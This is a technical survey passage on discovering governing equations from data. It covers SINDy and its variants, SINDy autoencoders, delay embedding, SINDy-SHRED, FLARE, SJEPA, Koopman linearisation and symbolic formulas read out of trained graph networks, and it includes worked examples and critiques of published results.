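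Li and colleagues recommend normalising the library's columns when the terms differ greatly in size. Dividing each column by its length turns the three coefficients of the first fit into 0.078, 7.3 and 9.8. In the new units all three are 100 times larger, so their ratios stay the same and the constant is still clearly the smallest. Normalising is especially important for hidden states, because training can make one coordinate far larger than another.

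The user still has to choose the threshold λ. Brunton and colleagues suggest holding back some data, fitting models over a range of thresholds, and picking the one at the elbow, beyond which extra terms hardly improve accuracy. Noise can make the elbow hard to identify, as it can with the Pareto front in symbolic regression.

### Unstable terms and ensembles

With few or noisy data, changing a handful of samples can change which terms are selected. In the worked example, we can test this by leaving out each of the four points in turn and fitting the other three. The constant is 0.05 in three of the fits, so it falls below the threshold of 0.1 and is dropped, but without the point at x = 0 it is −0.17 and is kept. The terms x and x² are kept in all four fits. The constant therefore looks doubtful, which a single fit to three points would not have shown.

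Fasel, Kutz and colleagues (2021) do this systematically in *Ensemble-SINDy*. From m samples they draw m at random with replacement, so each draw includes about 63% of the originals on average. They run SINDy on the draw and repeat this many times. A term's inclusion probability is the share of runs in which it survives. They drop terms with a low inclusion probability and set each remaining coefficient to its mean or median over the runs. The median is less sensitive to a few bad fits. A variant draws random subsets of the library instead of the data. It can remove irrelevant terms from a large library before the main fit, and the smaller regressions are much faster.

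They report recovering partial differential equations, which describe change in space as well as time, from data with more than twice as much noise as earlier work could handle. They also recovered a predator–prey law from yearly records of lynx and hare pelts from 1900 to 1920. The method takes seconds, while Bayesian methods that estimate similar uncertainties take several hours.

Inclusion probability measures how stable a term is when the samples change, not how likely the term is to belong in the true law. If the library lacks the right term, every run may select the same substitute.

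### Library columns that are nearly the same

Regression can't separate the effects of terms if, over the recorded data, one term's column in Θ is nearly proportional to another or nearly a linear combination of several others. The condition number of Θ measures how much errors in the data can grow in the coefficients. Li and colleagues warn that high-degree polynomials tend to make this number large.

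Shifting the variable in the worked example makes some fitted coefficients less accurate. Let v = x + 10, so that the four measurements are at v = 10, 11, 12 and 13. Over this short range, far from zero, the columns 1, v and v² are close to collinear. The true law becomes dv/dt = −120 + 22v − v², and fitting the same four noisy rates gives −118.5 + 21.75v − 0.99v². The errors that moved the constant by 0.039 before now move it by 1.5. The law also has three terms instead of two, although the system is the same.

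In some cases, the columns are identical. Suppose x = e^(−t) and y = e^(−2t). Then y = x², and no amount of data from that trajectory can distinguish dy/dt = −2y from dy/dt = −2x². Brunton and colleagues had this problem with a three-variable linear system. SINDy identified it correctly with polynomials up to second or third degree, but the selection became ambiguous when they added fourth- and fifth-degree terms. They suggest starting with a small library and adding higher-order terms gradually.

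Brunton and colleagues also studied a more important case, water or air flowing past a cylinder, where vortices peel off alternately on each side. They reduced the 292,500 numbers describing the simulated flow to three variables, with x and y for the oscillation and z for a shift in the average flow. Once the flow has settled, z is nearly proportional to x² + y², so xz is hard to distinguish from x³ + xy². When the data included the approach to the settled state, SINDy found quadratic equations, consistent with the equations of fluid motion, which are also quadratic. Without that part of the data, it returned cubic equations, which describe the settled oscillation but not how the flow reaches it.

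The same thing could easily happen with a network. If its hidden states stay close to a thin set on ordinary inputs, trajectories from those inputs may fit several quite different equations equally well. Starting the network from unusual states would help distinguish between those equations.

A partial remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients and prevents large coefficients from cancelling one another. Fasel and colleagues use thresholding with a ridge penalty for partial differential equations, whose library columns are often highly correlated. Messenger and Bortz needed a similar penalty for the predator–prey model because its library was nearly singular. The penalty makes the answer more stable, but it doesn't add the missing information about which term is right.

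### When the right term is not in the library

SINDy can combine only the candidate terms it is given. If sin θ is not among them, the regression will approximate a pendulum's equation with a polynomial, as Schmidt and Lipson's search did.

One extension handles fractions. The law dx/dt = x/(1 + x) isn't a sum of polynomial terms, but multiplying through by 1 + x gives

dx/dt + x dx/dt − x = 0,

which has only three. *Sparse reduced-order modeling* (2017) describes the general approach, known as implicit SINDy: put products of states and derivatives into the library as well, and look for the sparsest combination that is always zero. The drawback is that noise in the derivatives now affects several columns of the library, where before it affected only the left-hand side.

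Compositions such as sin(x²) need a different approach. *Generalizing the SINDy approach with nested neural networks* (Fiorini, Flint and colleagues, 2024) adds layers before and after the usual SINDy layer, so that the model can form products and put one function inside another. This makes the regression nonlinear and much harder to fit. Fiorini, Flint and colleagues recovered simple trigonometric functions, but for more complex systems they obtained formulas they call "false but accurate".

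Two more recent proposals also build the terms during fitting. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) uses Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a function of one variable on each connection, and gives sin(x + y²) as an example of what such a model can express. *AC-SINDy* (2026) constructs terms from chains of additions and multiplications and reuses intermediate results. This might help with an expression like (x + y + z)⁵, which is hardly sparse when expanded into its 21 terms but can be computed with two additions and three multiplications. All of these extensions are more complicated than SINDy, but they allow some of the freedom of symbolic regression.

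### Seventy chaotic systems

For years, most papers on SINDy tested it on a few familiar systems, such as Lorenz. Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, used 70 systems from dysts, William Gilpin's collection of chaotic systems with known equations. Of these, 54 have three variables and 16 have four, and none has terms above fourth degree. (Later work on world models also uses dysts systems, with some of the variables hidden.)

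They gave every system the same library of all polynomials up to fourth degree (35 terms for three variables and 70 for four), so the right terms were always available. For each system, they simulated five training and five test trajectories of 1,000 points, covering ten periods of the motion. They compared thresholded least squares with the LASSO and two other solvers, SR3 and MIOSR. SR3 relaxes the sparse regression into an easier problem. MIOSR searches over which terms to include and can often prove that its choice is the best possible. They also ran thresholded least squares in the weak form. For thresholding, they tried 300 thresholds on ten random halves of each system's data, a total of 210,000 models, which took about ten minutes on one processor.

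On clean data, all the solvers except the LASSO regularly produced coefficients within 1% of the truth and rates of change within 10%. The equations usually reproduced the attractor from new starting points. The LASSO did worse, although it lost less accuracy to noise than some of the others did. Kaptanoglu and colleagues note that the LASSO is known to keep irrelevant terms when certain conditions on the library fail, as it did with the constant in the worked example.

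With one percent noise, only a few of the typical thresholding models still had rates of change within 10%, and for eight of the 70 systems no simulated trajectory stayed bounded or even roughly resembled the attractor. That is a poor result for so little noise, given that the library was known to be right. Kaptanoglu and colleagues also chose the thresholds using noise-free test trajectories, which an experimenter wouldn't have. MIOSR had the lowest average coefficient error of the solvers that differentiate the data, but took much more computing time. The weak form recovered the coefficients best of all. It helped even on clean data, probably because finite differences between samples are never exact, so it is worth considering for activations too.

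They also found that the errors depended only weakly on how chaotic or nonlinear the system was and how long its equations were, but this finding applies to systems whose terms are all in the library.

Kaptanoglu and colleagues point out that a model with many small, false terms can predict the rates of change very well near the attractor even though its coefficients are wrong. Farther from the attractor, those terms can dominate and make a simulation diverge. For this reason they did not normalise the library columns. Where the variables are large, thresholding unnormalised coefficients tends to remove high-degree terms first, which are the terms most likely to make a simulation diverge. The usual advice is to normalise, and the better choice depends on whether the aim is a stable simulation or a fair comparison of terms.

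### Speed against freedom of form

Brunton and colleagues criticised symbolic regression as computationally demanding, hard to scale and prone to overfitting. Kaptanoglu and colleagues put SINDy's thresholded least squares at about 0.001 core-hours per system. They put each of the methods in an earlier study, most of which used genetic programming, at roughly 200 core-hours, or 200,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the SINDy library contained only polynomials, and knowing in advance that the law is a short polynomial removes much of the search.

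SINDy is fast enough to fit thousands of models, so users can try many thresholds and see which terms are stable. It also gives the same answer every time it runs on the same data, whereas a genetic search may not. When an exact solver such as MIOSR finishes its proof, a poor fit shows that no equally short combination of the library's terms fits the data better, which a failed free-form search can't show.

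Symbolic regression has the advantage over SINDy when the form of the law is unknown. It can find sin(kθ) with k unknown, a fraction, or one function inside another, without anyone listing them first. SINDy needs a good guess at the terms and a small number of variables.

Both methods take the variables as given. Brunton and colleagues suggested that a further change of coordinates might make an equation sparser. In 2019, researchers began to learn those coordinates from the data by training SINDy inside an autoencoder.

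## Learning coordinates and equations together (from 2019)

A law that is short in the right variables can be hopelessly long in the ones a camera or sensor records. Take a pendulum whose angle z obeys z″ = −sin z, filmed so that the weight appears as a bright, blurred spot. Let p be the brightness at the lowest point of the swing, equal to 1 when the spot is centred there. If the spot is Gaussian with p = e^(−40(1 − cos z)), differentiating twice and eliminating the angle gives

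p″ = p′²/p − c p′²/(40(1 − c²)p) + 40(1 − c²)p,  where c = 1 + (ln p)/40.

No ordinary SINDy library contains these terms, and this is the law for only one pixel out of thousands. Principal components don't help much, because they combine the pixels linearly and a moving spot needs many such combinations. An autoencoder can compress each frame to a single number, but that number could just as well be z + z³ as the angle z. Both determine the frame, but z + z³ obeys a much messier law.

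*Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) therefore trained the autoencoder and the SINDy model at the same time, so the coordinates had to both reconstruct the data and obey a short equation.

### The SINDy autoencoder

The encoder φ maps a measurement x to latent coordinates z = φ(x), and the decoder ψ reconstructs the measurement as ψ(z). The researcher chooses the number of coordinates and a library Θ(z). The latent equation is dz/dt = Θ(z)Ξ, and training adjusts the coefficients Ξ together with the weights of both networks.

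SINDy needs the rates of change of z, which nobody has measured and which change whenever the encoder does. The chain rule supplies them from the rates of change of x:

dz/dt = ∇φ(x) dx/dt.

Here ∇φ(x) is the matrix of the encoder's partial derivatives, which software can calculate exactly. For a pendulum of length 1 tracked by its horizontal position x and height y, an encoder that had learned the angle θ would have the partial derivatives −y and x. The rule then gives dθ/dt = −y(dx/dt) + x(dy/dt), the correct angular velocity.

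Training minimises the sum of four terms, averaged over the samples where they depend on data:

‖x − ψ(z)‖² + λ₁‖dx/dt − ∇ψ(z)Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₂‖∇φ(x) dx/dt − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₃‖Ξ‖₁.

The first is the reconstruction error, which stops the encoder from discarding information. Without it, the encoder could output a constant, and the law dz/dt = 0 would fit perfectly.

The third loss term compares the latent rates from the chain rule with those from the equation. It makes the equation describe how the coordinates move, but the network can also lower this term by shrinking the coordinates, without making the equation more accurate. If z becomes 100 times smaller, the decoder can undo the change, while an error of the same relative size adds 10,000 times less to the loss because the error is squared.

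The second term prevents this by converting the equation's prediction back into a rate of change of the original data, whose units the network can't change. It can also replace the third term. When reconstruction is exact, dx/dt = ∇ψ(z) dz/dt, so the second error is ∇ψ(z) times the latent error. If every small change in z changes the decoder's output, the second error is zero only when the latent error is zero. In their Lorenz experiment, Champion and colleagues set the third term's weight, λ₂, to zero.

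The last term is the L1 penalty, without which most of the library would stay in the equation. Because a penalty alone rarely makes coefficients exactly zero, training also includes a thresholding schedule. All coefficients start at 1, and every 500 epochs (passes through the training data), the program permanently removes those smaller than 0.1 in magnitude. It then drops the L1 penalty and trains for another 1,000 epochs with only the surviving terms, so that their coefficients can recover from the shrinkage the penalty caused. This final step corresponds to the refit in ordinary SINDy.

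As in ordinary SINDy, what the cutoff of 0.1 removes depends on the units, but here the network chooses them.

### Three experiments and thirty runs

Champion and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, training ten times on each from different random weights. They chose the run with the lowest error among those with the fewest terms.

| | Lorenz | Reaction–diffusion | Pendulum film |
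|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per snapshot | 128 | 10,000 | 2,601 |
| Latent coordinates | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Terms in the selected law | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Unexplained variance: data | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |
| Unexplained variance: rates of the data | 0.0002 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |
| Unexplained variance: latent rates | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

(For the pendulum, the last two rows refer to second derivatives.)

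For the Lorenz test, they spread the three variables and their cubes over 128 measurements, using six fixed patterns. There were 512,000 training samples, and the library held all polynomials up to third degree, giving 60 possible coefficients. The selected run found

dz₁/dt = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂
dz₂/dt = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃
dz₃/dt = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂.

The textbook system also has seven terms, but they are different ones. It has no constant in the third equation, and its second equation contains the first variable on its own. An affine transformation accounts for the difference. Put z₁ = a, z₂ = −0.917b and z₃ = 0.524c − 2.665. The shift in z₃ removes the constant and creates the missing term:

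da/dt = −10.0a + 10.0b
db/dt = 27.7a − 0.9b − 5.5ac
dc/dt = −2.7c + 5.5ab.

Multiplying a, b and c by 5.5 then turns the two remaining 5.5s into 1s, as in the textbook form. The transformation was chosen with knowledge of the answer, but it has too little freedom to make just any system look like Lorenz. Once the equations are in textbook form, four numbers remain that no further rescaling can adjust: 10.0, 27.7, 0.9 and 2.7. They are close to the true values of 10, 28, 1 and 2.67, which is strong evidence that the method had found the right system.

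Only two of the ten runs recovered the seven-term model. Two others ended with ten terms, one with 11, and five with 15 or more. All ten models explained over 99% of the variance in the data and its rates of change, and the ten-term models were more accurate than the seven-term ones, so choosing by accuracy alone would have selected a wrong equation. In the published version of the paper, Champion and colleagues also tested the selected model from starting points outside the training range. They report that its error in the data's rates of change rose from 0.0002 to 0.126.

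In the pendulum film, a bright spot moved across a grid of 51 by 51 pixels. The library included sin z, and five of the ten runs found z″ = −sin z. These were also the five most accurate runs. One run settled on a linear oscillator, and the other four had an extra term. Including sin z also helped fix the scale of the coordinate. If the network had doubled its coordinate, u = 2z, the law would have been u″ = −2 sin(u/2), and sin(u/2) wasn't in the library. A polynomial library can't fix the scale for Lorenz, because polynomials remain polynomials of the same degree under any affine transformation.

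Reaction–diffusion equations describe substances that react with one another and spread. The equations used here produce a rotating spiral, which was given to the network as images of 100 by 100 points. Of ten runs, six found a nonlinear oscillation and three a linear one, each with two terms, while the tenth found a model with three terms. The linear and nonlinear two-term models had similar errors, and both predicted the test data. All the data came from a single starting pattern whose motion is close to a repeating loop. Several laws can fit such data, as with the settled flow past a cylinder. Learning the coordinates adds further freedom, which theorists later worked out in general.

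Champion and colleagues say their method needs nearly noise-free data because it uses dx/dt as an input. Where noise is a problem, they suggest fitting the next value instead. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates noise from signal, and *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) gives the method a Bayesian form. Neither makes the encoder easier to read, and a neural network still defines the variables in the latent equation, even if that equation fits on one line.

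### Reconstructing a state from one measurement

The SINDy autoencoder assumes that each snapshot determines the state. The 128 Lorenz measurements do, but a single sensor usually doesn't, and a still image of a pendulum doesn't show its velocity. (The pendulum experiment got around this by supplying first and second derivatives.)

Delay embedding, the stacking of successive readings, can make up for this. Takens' theorem (1981) gives conditions under which it works. If a system has m state variables and we record just one quantity, stacks of more than 2m successive readings trace out a smoothly stretched and bent copy of the system's attractor. Each point on the copy corresponds to one state, so no information about the state is lost.

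The choice of sensor matters. In the Lorenz system, changing the signs of both x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so every trajectory has a counterpart with the same values of z. Someone who measures only z cannot tell which of the two occurred, however long the record.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to turn the copy back into variables with a simple law. Bakarji, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Governing Equations from Partial Measurements with Deep Delay Autoencoders*, trained a SINDy autoencoder to do so. For the Lorenz system, they recorded only x, in stacks of 128 readings, and used three latent coordinates. They added two losses. One forces the first coordinate to equal x, which gives at least one variable a known meaning. For the other, they simulated the latent equation forward and compared its first coordinate with the readings that followed. An autoencoder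 trained only to reconstruct its input had an error of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, but its coordinates looked unlikely to yield a short law.

With the SINDy losses included, one well-tuned run produced

dz₁/dt = −16z₁ + 2.5z₂z₃
dz₂/dt = 8z₂ − 16z₁z₃
dz₃/dt = 8z₂² − 1.4z₃².

This system has six terms, one fewer than the original, but four are nonlinear instead of two. Bakarji and colleagues describe the new attractor as almost a scaled and shifted version of the old one.

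No affine transformation can turn the new equations into the Lorenz system, because the two systems have different divergences. The divergence is the sum of the derivatives of each equation's right-hand side with respect to its own variable. It measures how fast a small cloud of states expands or shrinks, and affine transformations don't change it. The divergence is −13.67 everywhere for the textbook Lorenz system and −13.6 for the law that Champion and colleagues found. For the new equations it is −8 − 2.8z₃, which varies from place to place. The new equations may be related to Lorenz by a nonlinear change of coordinates, or they may describe a different system with a similar-looking attractor.

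The result also depended on the starting coefficients. Training consistently led to a two-lobed attractor when they started near the true values, but often didn't when they started at random. Bakarji and colleagues say it is unknown whether any loss function could recover the original equations from one variable and a random start.

They then tried the method on a video of a real waterwheel whose chaotic motion resembles the Lorenz system. They calculated the wheel's angular velocity from the angle of the spokes in each frame and used that as the only input. The learned equation roughly reproduced the attractor's two lobes, but it kept 32 of the 60 possible terms, so it predicts the motion without explaining much about it.

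### SINDy-SHRED: a recurrent network with no latent derivatives

*Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder* (Gao, Williams and Kutz, 2025) introduced SINDy-SHRED, which removes the need for derivatives and for an encoder that takes full snapshots. It feeds recent readings from a few sensors to a small recurrent network, whose hidden state serves as the latent coordinates. A decoder then reconstructs the whole field, such as a complete video frame, from that hidden state.

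To shape the hidden state, the method starts from its present value and moves it forward with the candidate equation in k small steps of length h:

z → z + hΘ(z)Ξ.

The loss compares the hidden state predicted by the equation with the one the recurrent network computes from the next readings, so training adjusts both the network and the equation to bring them into agreement. At first the hidden state may not follow any short equation, so Gao and colleagues fit several SINDy models at once, with different degrees of sparsity, and let the network and the models approach each other gradually. They say that derivatives computed through an encoder, as in the SINDy autoencoder, fluctuate during training and can destabilise it.

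The journal version compares the methods on a video of a real rod swinging on a nail. Over the last 75 of 275 predicted frames, Gao and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0053 for SINDy-SHRED and 0.0152 for the SINDy autoencoder. Over the first 100 frames the two were about equal, and two ordinary video-prediction networks did better. The advantage therefore appears in long rollouts, where the other networks' frames blurred into an average. The equation found was

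z″ = −10.87 sin z + 0.17(z′)² − 0.06(z′)³ + 0.48 sin z′.

Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the last three terms as complex damping from friction on the nail is hard to accept, because together these terms make small swings grow, whereas friction makes them shrink. When the rod moves slowly, sin z′ is about equal to z′, so the last term pushes in the direction of motion and outweighs the other two. The formula may describe the recorded swings well, but it does not correctly describe how a pendulum comes to rest.

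Training shaped this hidden state to obey a short equation, so the equation's existence gives little reason to expect one in a recurrent network trained only on its task.

### FLARE: keeping outside forces out of the coordinates

The systems discussed so far evolve without external input. In an earthquake, a building's future motion depends on how the ground shakes as well as on the building's current state. Recurrent networks likewise depend on both their inputs and their current state. In *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt the SINDy autoencoder to such systems and call their version FLARE.

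FLARE's encoder receives a short history of the system's response but not the external input u. The input enters only through the library, so the latent equation is dz/dt = Θ(z, u)Ξ. This keeps the system's state separate from the external forcing. To predict, FLARE encodes the history up to the present, then runs the equation forward under a given future input with no further measurements. It also estimates the number of latent coordinates from the data, whereas Champion and colleagues had to choose it by hand.

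Zhu and colleagues first tested FLARE on three known systems hidden in 64 measurements. It recovered the governing equation of a forced, damped pendulum directly. For a two-variable oscillator and a rotating rigid body, the recovered equations matched the true ones only after an affine transformation fitted using the true variables.

They then simulated a heated plate, a robot arm and a two-storey frame in an earthquake, and tested 500-step predictions under types of input absent from training. The table gives errors as a percentage of the response's normal scale.

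| | Plate | Robot arm | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 3.2 | 1.6 | 14.1 |
| Best of nine other methods | 4.5 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| SINDy autoencoder with inputs | 40.8 | diverged | diverged |

FLARE beats the best alternative by a small margin, although that alternative was a different method each time. Its margin over the SINDy autoencoder is much larger. Part of that gap may reflect how well Zhu and colleagues tuned the autoencoder, but it fits the earlier evidence that the original design is hard to train. No short true law was available for comparison in these three systems, so the results support the predictions but not the individual terms in the equations.

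### SJEPA: predicting without reconstructing

Reconstruction has a cost. A decoder that must reproduce every pixel also forces the latent coordinates to carry the background, the lighting and anything else in the frame. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) avoid this by predicting the future frame's latent coordinates instead of its pixels. The predictor is usually a neural network. Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, replaces it with a symbolic law plus a neural correction:

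predicted z = F(z) + c(z).

F is a short formula, and c is a small network that models effects the permitted terms can't express, such as friction when the library has no friction term. A penalty on c makes it less likely to model effects that F could express. Huang points out that prediction error alone can't determine how to divide the effects between F and c, so the split depends partly on the chosen penalties.

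Without a decoder, the encoder can eliminate prediction error by mapping every frame to the same point. The law "nothing changes" is then perfectly accurate and as short as possible. Huang shows that favouring simpler laws pushes training towards this collapse, and that the collapse happens in practice unless a constraint prevents it. SJEPA therefore adds a penalty that keeps the coordinates varied and informative.

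Huang reports that in pendulum experiments, learning the coordinates and equation together produced much simpler laws and more accurate long rollouts than fitting an equation to coordinates that had already been learned. This matters for interpreting an existing network because its hidden states are already fixed. A researcher can still learn a further change of coordinates on top of them, but retraining the network to simplify its own variables would change the network being studied. The learned coordinates also may not be an affine transformation of the pendulum's true variables, so a short SJEPA equation can be even harder to compare with the textbook equation than the Lorenz result was.

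### More variables and a linear law

All these designs look for few variables and accept a nonlinear law. The Koopman approach, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, accepts more variables in return for a linear one. It follows functions of the state in addition to, or instead of, the state itself. Take

dx/dt = −x,  dy/dt = x² − 3y.

Adding a third variable, w = x², makes the system exactly linear. By the chain rule, dw/dt = 2x(−x) = −2w, and the second equation becomes dy/dt = w − 3y. Linear systems have explicit solutions, and their growth rates and frequencies immediately show whether the motion is stable.

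This trick often fails because each new variable requires another. For dx/dt = 2x − x², adding w = x² gives dw/dt = 4w − 2x³, so x³ must be added too, then x⁴, and so on. The function u = x/(2 − x) does obey a linear law, du/dt = 2u, but it becomes infinite at x = 2, the value where the system settles. The original law has two isolated rest points, 0 and 2, and a linear law with finitely many variables can't have exactly two. In general, Koopman's linear law needs infinitely many variables, and practical methods approximate it with a few learned ones.

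Gao and colleagues made a linear version of their method by allowing only linear terms in the library. They compared it with the nonlinear version on a video of dyed water flowing past a cylinder, using 200 of the video's 400,000 pixels. The nonlinear law used four variables and had a mean squared prediction error of 0.030, while the linear law used six and had an error of 0.053. Vortices behind a cylinder settle into an oscillation of a particular size, which a nonlinear law can represent as a loop that attracts nearby states. A linear law can't represent this settling because its oscillations keep their initial size, grow, or shrink. One of the oscillations in the fitted linear law grows by about 12% per unit of time.

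A linear law works well when the physics is close to linear. In Zhu and colleagues' heated-plate test, a plain linear method had a lower error than FLARE (3.0% against 4.4%) on inputs similar to the training data. On the robot arm, the linear method's predictions diverged.

Sea-surface temperature also produced a linear law, even though Gao and colleagues allowed nonlinear terms. From weekly readings at 250 places, their method found three variables with

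dz₁/dt = 4.68z₂ − 2.37z₃
dz₂/dt = −3.10z₁ + 3.25z₃
dz₃/dt = 2.72z₁ − 5.55z₂.

Its solution contains the expected oscillation with a period of about a year. The oscillation fades at a rate of 0.0076 a year. Another part of the solution grows at 0.0153 a year, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of global warming. Predictions over 318 test weeks were off by 0.75 °C on average.

The equations can't support that reading. No variable appears in the equation for its own rate of change, which forces the growth and decay rates to sum to zero. The decay rate of the seasonal oscillation counts twice in that sum, so the growth rate must be exactly double that rate, whatever the climate is doing. The growth rate is also tiny compared with the coefficients, and changing the coefficient 4.68 to 4.60 would turn the growth into decay.

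## Formulas read out of trained graph networks (from 2020)

A SINDy autoencoder searches for its equation during training, so the equation helps shape the network. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network to make predictions first. They then used symbolic regression to find formulas that reproduce what the network's parts compute, and replaced those parts with the formulas. Each formula describes a function that the network applies once to a snapshot of a physical system, not a law for how hidden states change over time. Still, the network's internal values matched a physical quantity that was not labeled in the training data.

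### A network with the structure of Newtonian mechanics

A graph network represents a system as nodes joined by edges. For a group of planets, each node holds one body's position, velocity and mass, and an edge joins every pair. An edge function E takes the two bodies on an edge and outputs a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages arriving at each body, and a node function N turns the body's own properties and this sum into a prediction:

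acceleration of body i = N(vᵢ, Σⱼ E(vᵢ, vⱼ)).

Here vᵢ stands for the properties of body i. Both functions are small neural networks, shared across all pairs and bodies. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces between pairs of bodies add up, and dividing the total force on a body by its mass gives its acceleration. However, training compares only accelerations, so it does not require the messages to be forces.

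Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, gave an informal argument that it should become one anyway. Take a body with two neighbours. The first alone would send a message e₁ and cause an acceleration a₁, so N(e₁) = a₁, and likewise N(e₂) = a₂. With both present, the accelerations add:

N(e₁ + e₂) = a₁ + a₂ = N(e₁) + N(e₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear. If the messages also have as many components as the force, and N is invertible, each message component is a weighted sum of the force's components.

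The argument assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. A network trained on a fixed number can predict well without learning the force. For example, it can use long messages to pass on the senders' properties and leave the rest of the calculation to the node function. Cranmer and colleagues found that networks whose messages had more components than the force became much less accurate when bodies were added, while networks with two- or three-component messages lost less accuracy.

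Splitting the network into two functions also makes the symbolic search far smaller. If each function has a billion possible formulas, searching for both at once involves 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for each separately involves only two billion formulas in total. The 2020 paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked how symbolic regression would do without the network. Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw data for six bodies under an inverse-square law, and its formula for one body's acceleration didn't even contain that body's position.

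### What the messages contained

For the main experiments, Cranmer and colleagues simulated four or eight bodies in two and three dimensions under several force laws. They trained each network in four ways. The standard version had 100 message components and no restriction. The bottleneck version had only as many components as spatial dimensions. The other two kept long messages. The L1 version put an L1 penalty on them, with a weight of 0.01, and the KL version added noise to every component and penalised any that carried information.

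They then picked the two or three components that varied most (for the KL version, those that carried the most information) and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives the R² of these fits. A tick means that symbolic regression also recovered the force law.

| Force law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
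| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The bottleneck worked every time, but it requires knowing the dimension of the force in advance. The L1 penalty worked for everything except charges, without needing the dimension. Cranmer and colleagues write that L1 gave the highest correlations, but their table doesn't support this.

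For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network predicted accelerations more accurately than any other model in the study, but its largest message components were almost unrelated to the force. Accurate predictions therefore didn't guarantee that the messages were forces, even in a network with the right structure.

*SymTorch* later replaced the penalty with pruning, which removes message components during training. It recovered all four force laws it tested, including the charges, without being given the number of dimensions. Cranmer is one of its authors, so this isn't an independent check. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) applies the bottleneck idea to partial differential equations, typically with one or two message components.

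### From messages to formulas

For the symbolic search, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the single most important message component for 5,000 pairs of bodies. The inputs were the masses, the charges, the separations Δx and Δy (and Δz in three dimensions), and the distance r. Supplying r and the separations was a considerable help, because the network itself received only positions. For springs in two dimensions with the L1 penalty, Eureqa returned

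1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025.

This formula is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring of rest length 1 pulls with a force proportional to (Δx, Δy)(1 − 1/r), so the message component is the force measured along a tilted axis. The axis can be tilted because nothing in training requires the network's axes to align with the experimenter's.

Under the 1/r law, the formula chosen for the bottleneck network was (4.59mΔy − 15.5mΔx)/r², where m is the mass of the sending body. Its mean absolute error was 0.47, compared with 2.48 for the next simpler formula, and adding more terms reduced the error only to 0.38. The true force is proportional to both masses, but the formula omits the receiving body's mass. That mass cancels when force is converted to acceleration, so the message is strictly an acceleration.

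The standard for success was fairly generous. Any weighting of the force components counted, so a formula could leave one out. A review published by NeurIPS points out that a formula presented as a success for the three-dimensional inverse-square law contains no Δz. The formula has the right dependence on distance, but recovering the full force would require the other message components.

Some incorrect formulas also looked plausible. From a standard network under the 1/r law, the search returned (0.041 + m·c)/r, where c is 0.021 if Δz is positive and 0.067 otherwise. For the three-dimensional spring with the KL penalty, Eureqa returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, with no dependence on distance. Cranmer and colleagues nevertheless list that case as a success in their table, which they produced with PySR.

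They also tried a version that adds up energies instead of forces and derives the motion from the total. Here the message is a single number, so it needs no penalty. For charges q₁ and q₂, the search found

0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂.

Only the first term depends on position, and it is the correct electrical energy. The other terms don't affect the motion, so training could not remove them.

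### A formula for dark matter

The dark-matter experiment had no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each one is (its overdensity) from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. This is a static regression problem, not a law of motion. They took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and joined those within about 150 million light years of one another, which gave 30 million directed edges. With the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 message components varied appreciably. The formula they extracted for a halo of mass Mᵢ was

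overdensity = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ),  eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos. After they refitted the constants, its mean error was 0.088. A hand-designed formula based on the total mass within a fixed radius had an error of 0.121.

Cranmer and colleagues describe the neighbours' influence as scaling inversely with distance, but the fitted exponent C₇ is 20.3. With an exponent this high, the influence is almost constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. It is 89% of its full value at 90% of that distance and 13% at 110%. The formula therefore adds up mass inside a sphere, as the older formula does, but with a slightly soft edge. Some of its advantage may come from fitting the radius, which the older formula fixed at 20 units. More surprisingly, a second formula that used velocities and no masses had an error of 0.120, about the same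 as the older formula with masses.

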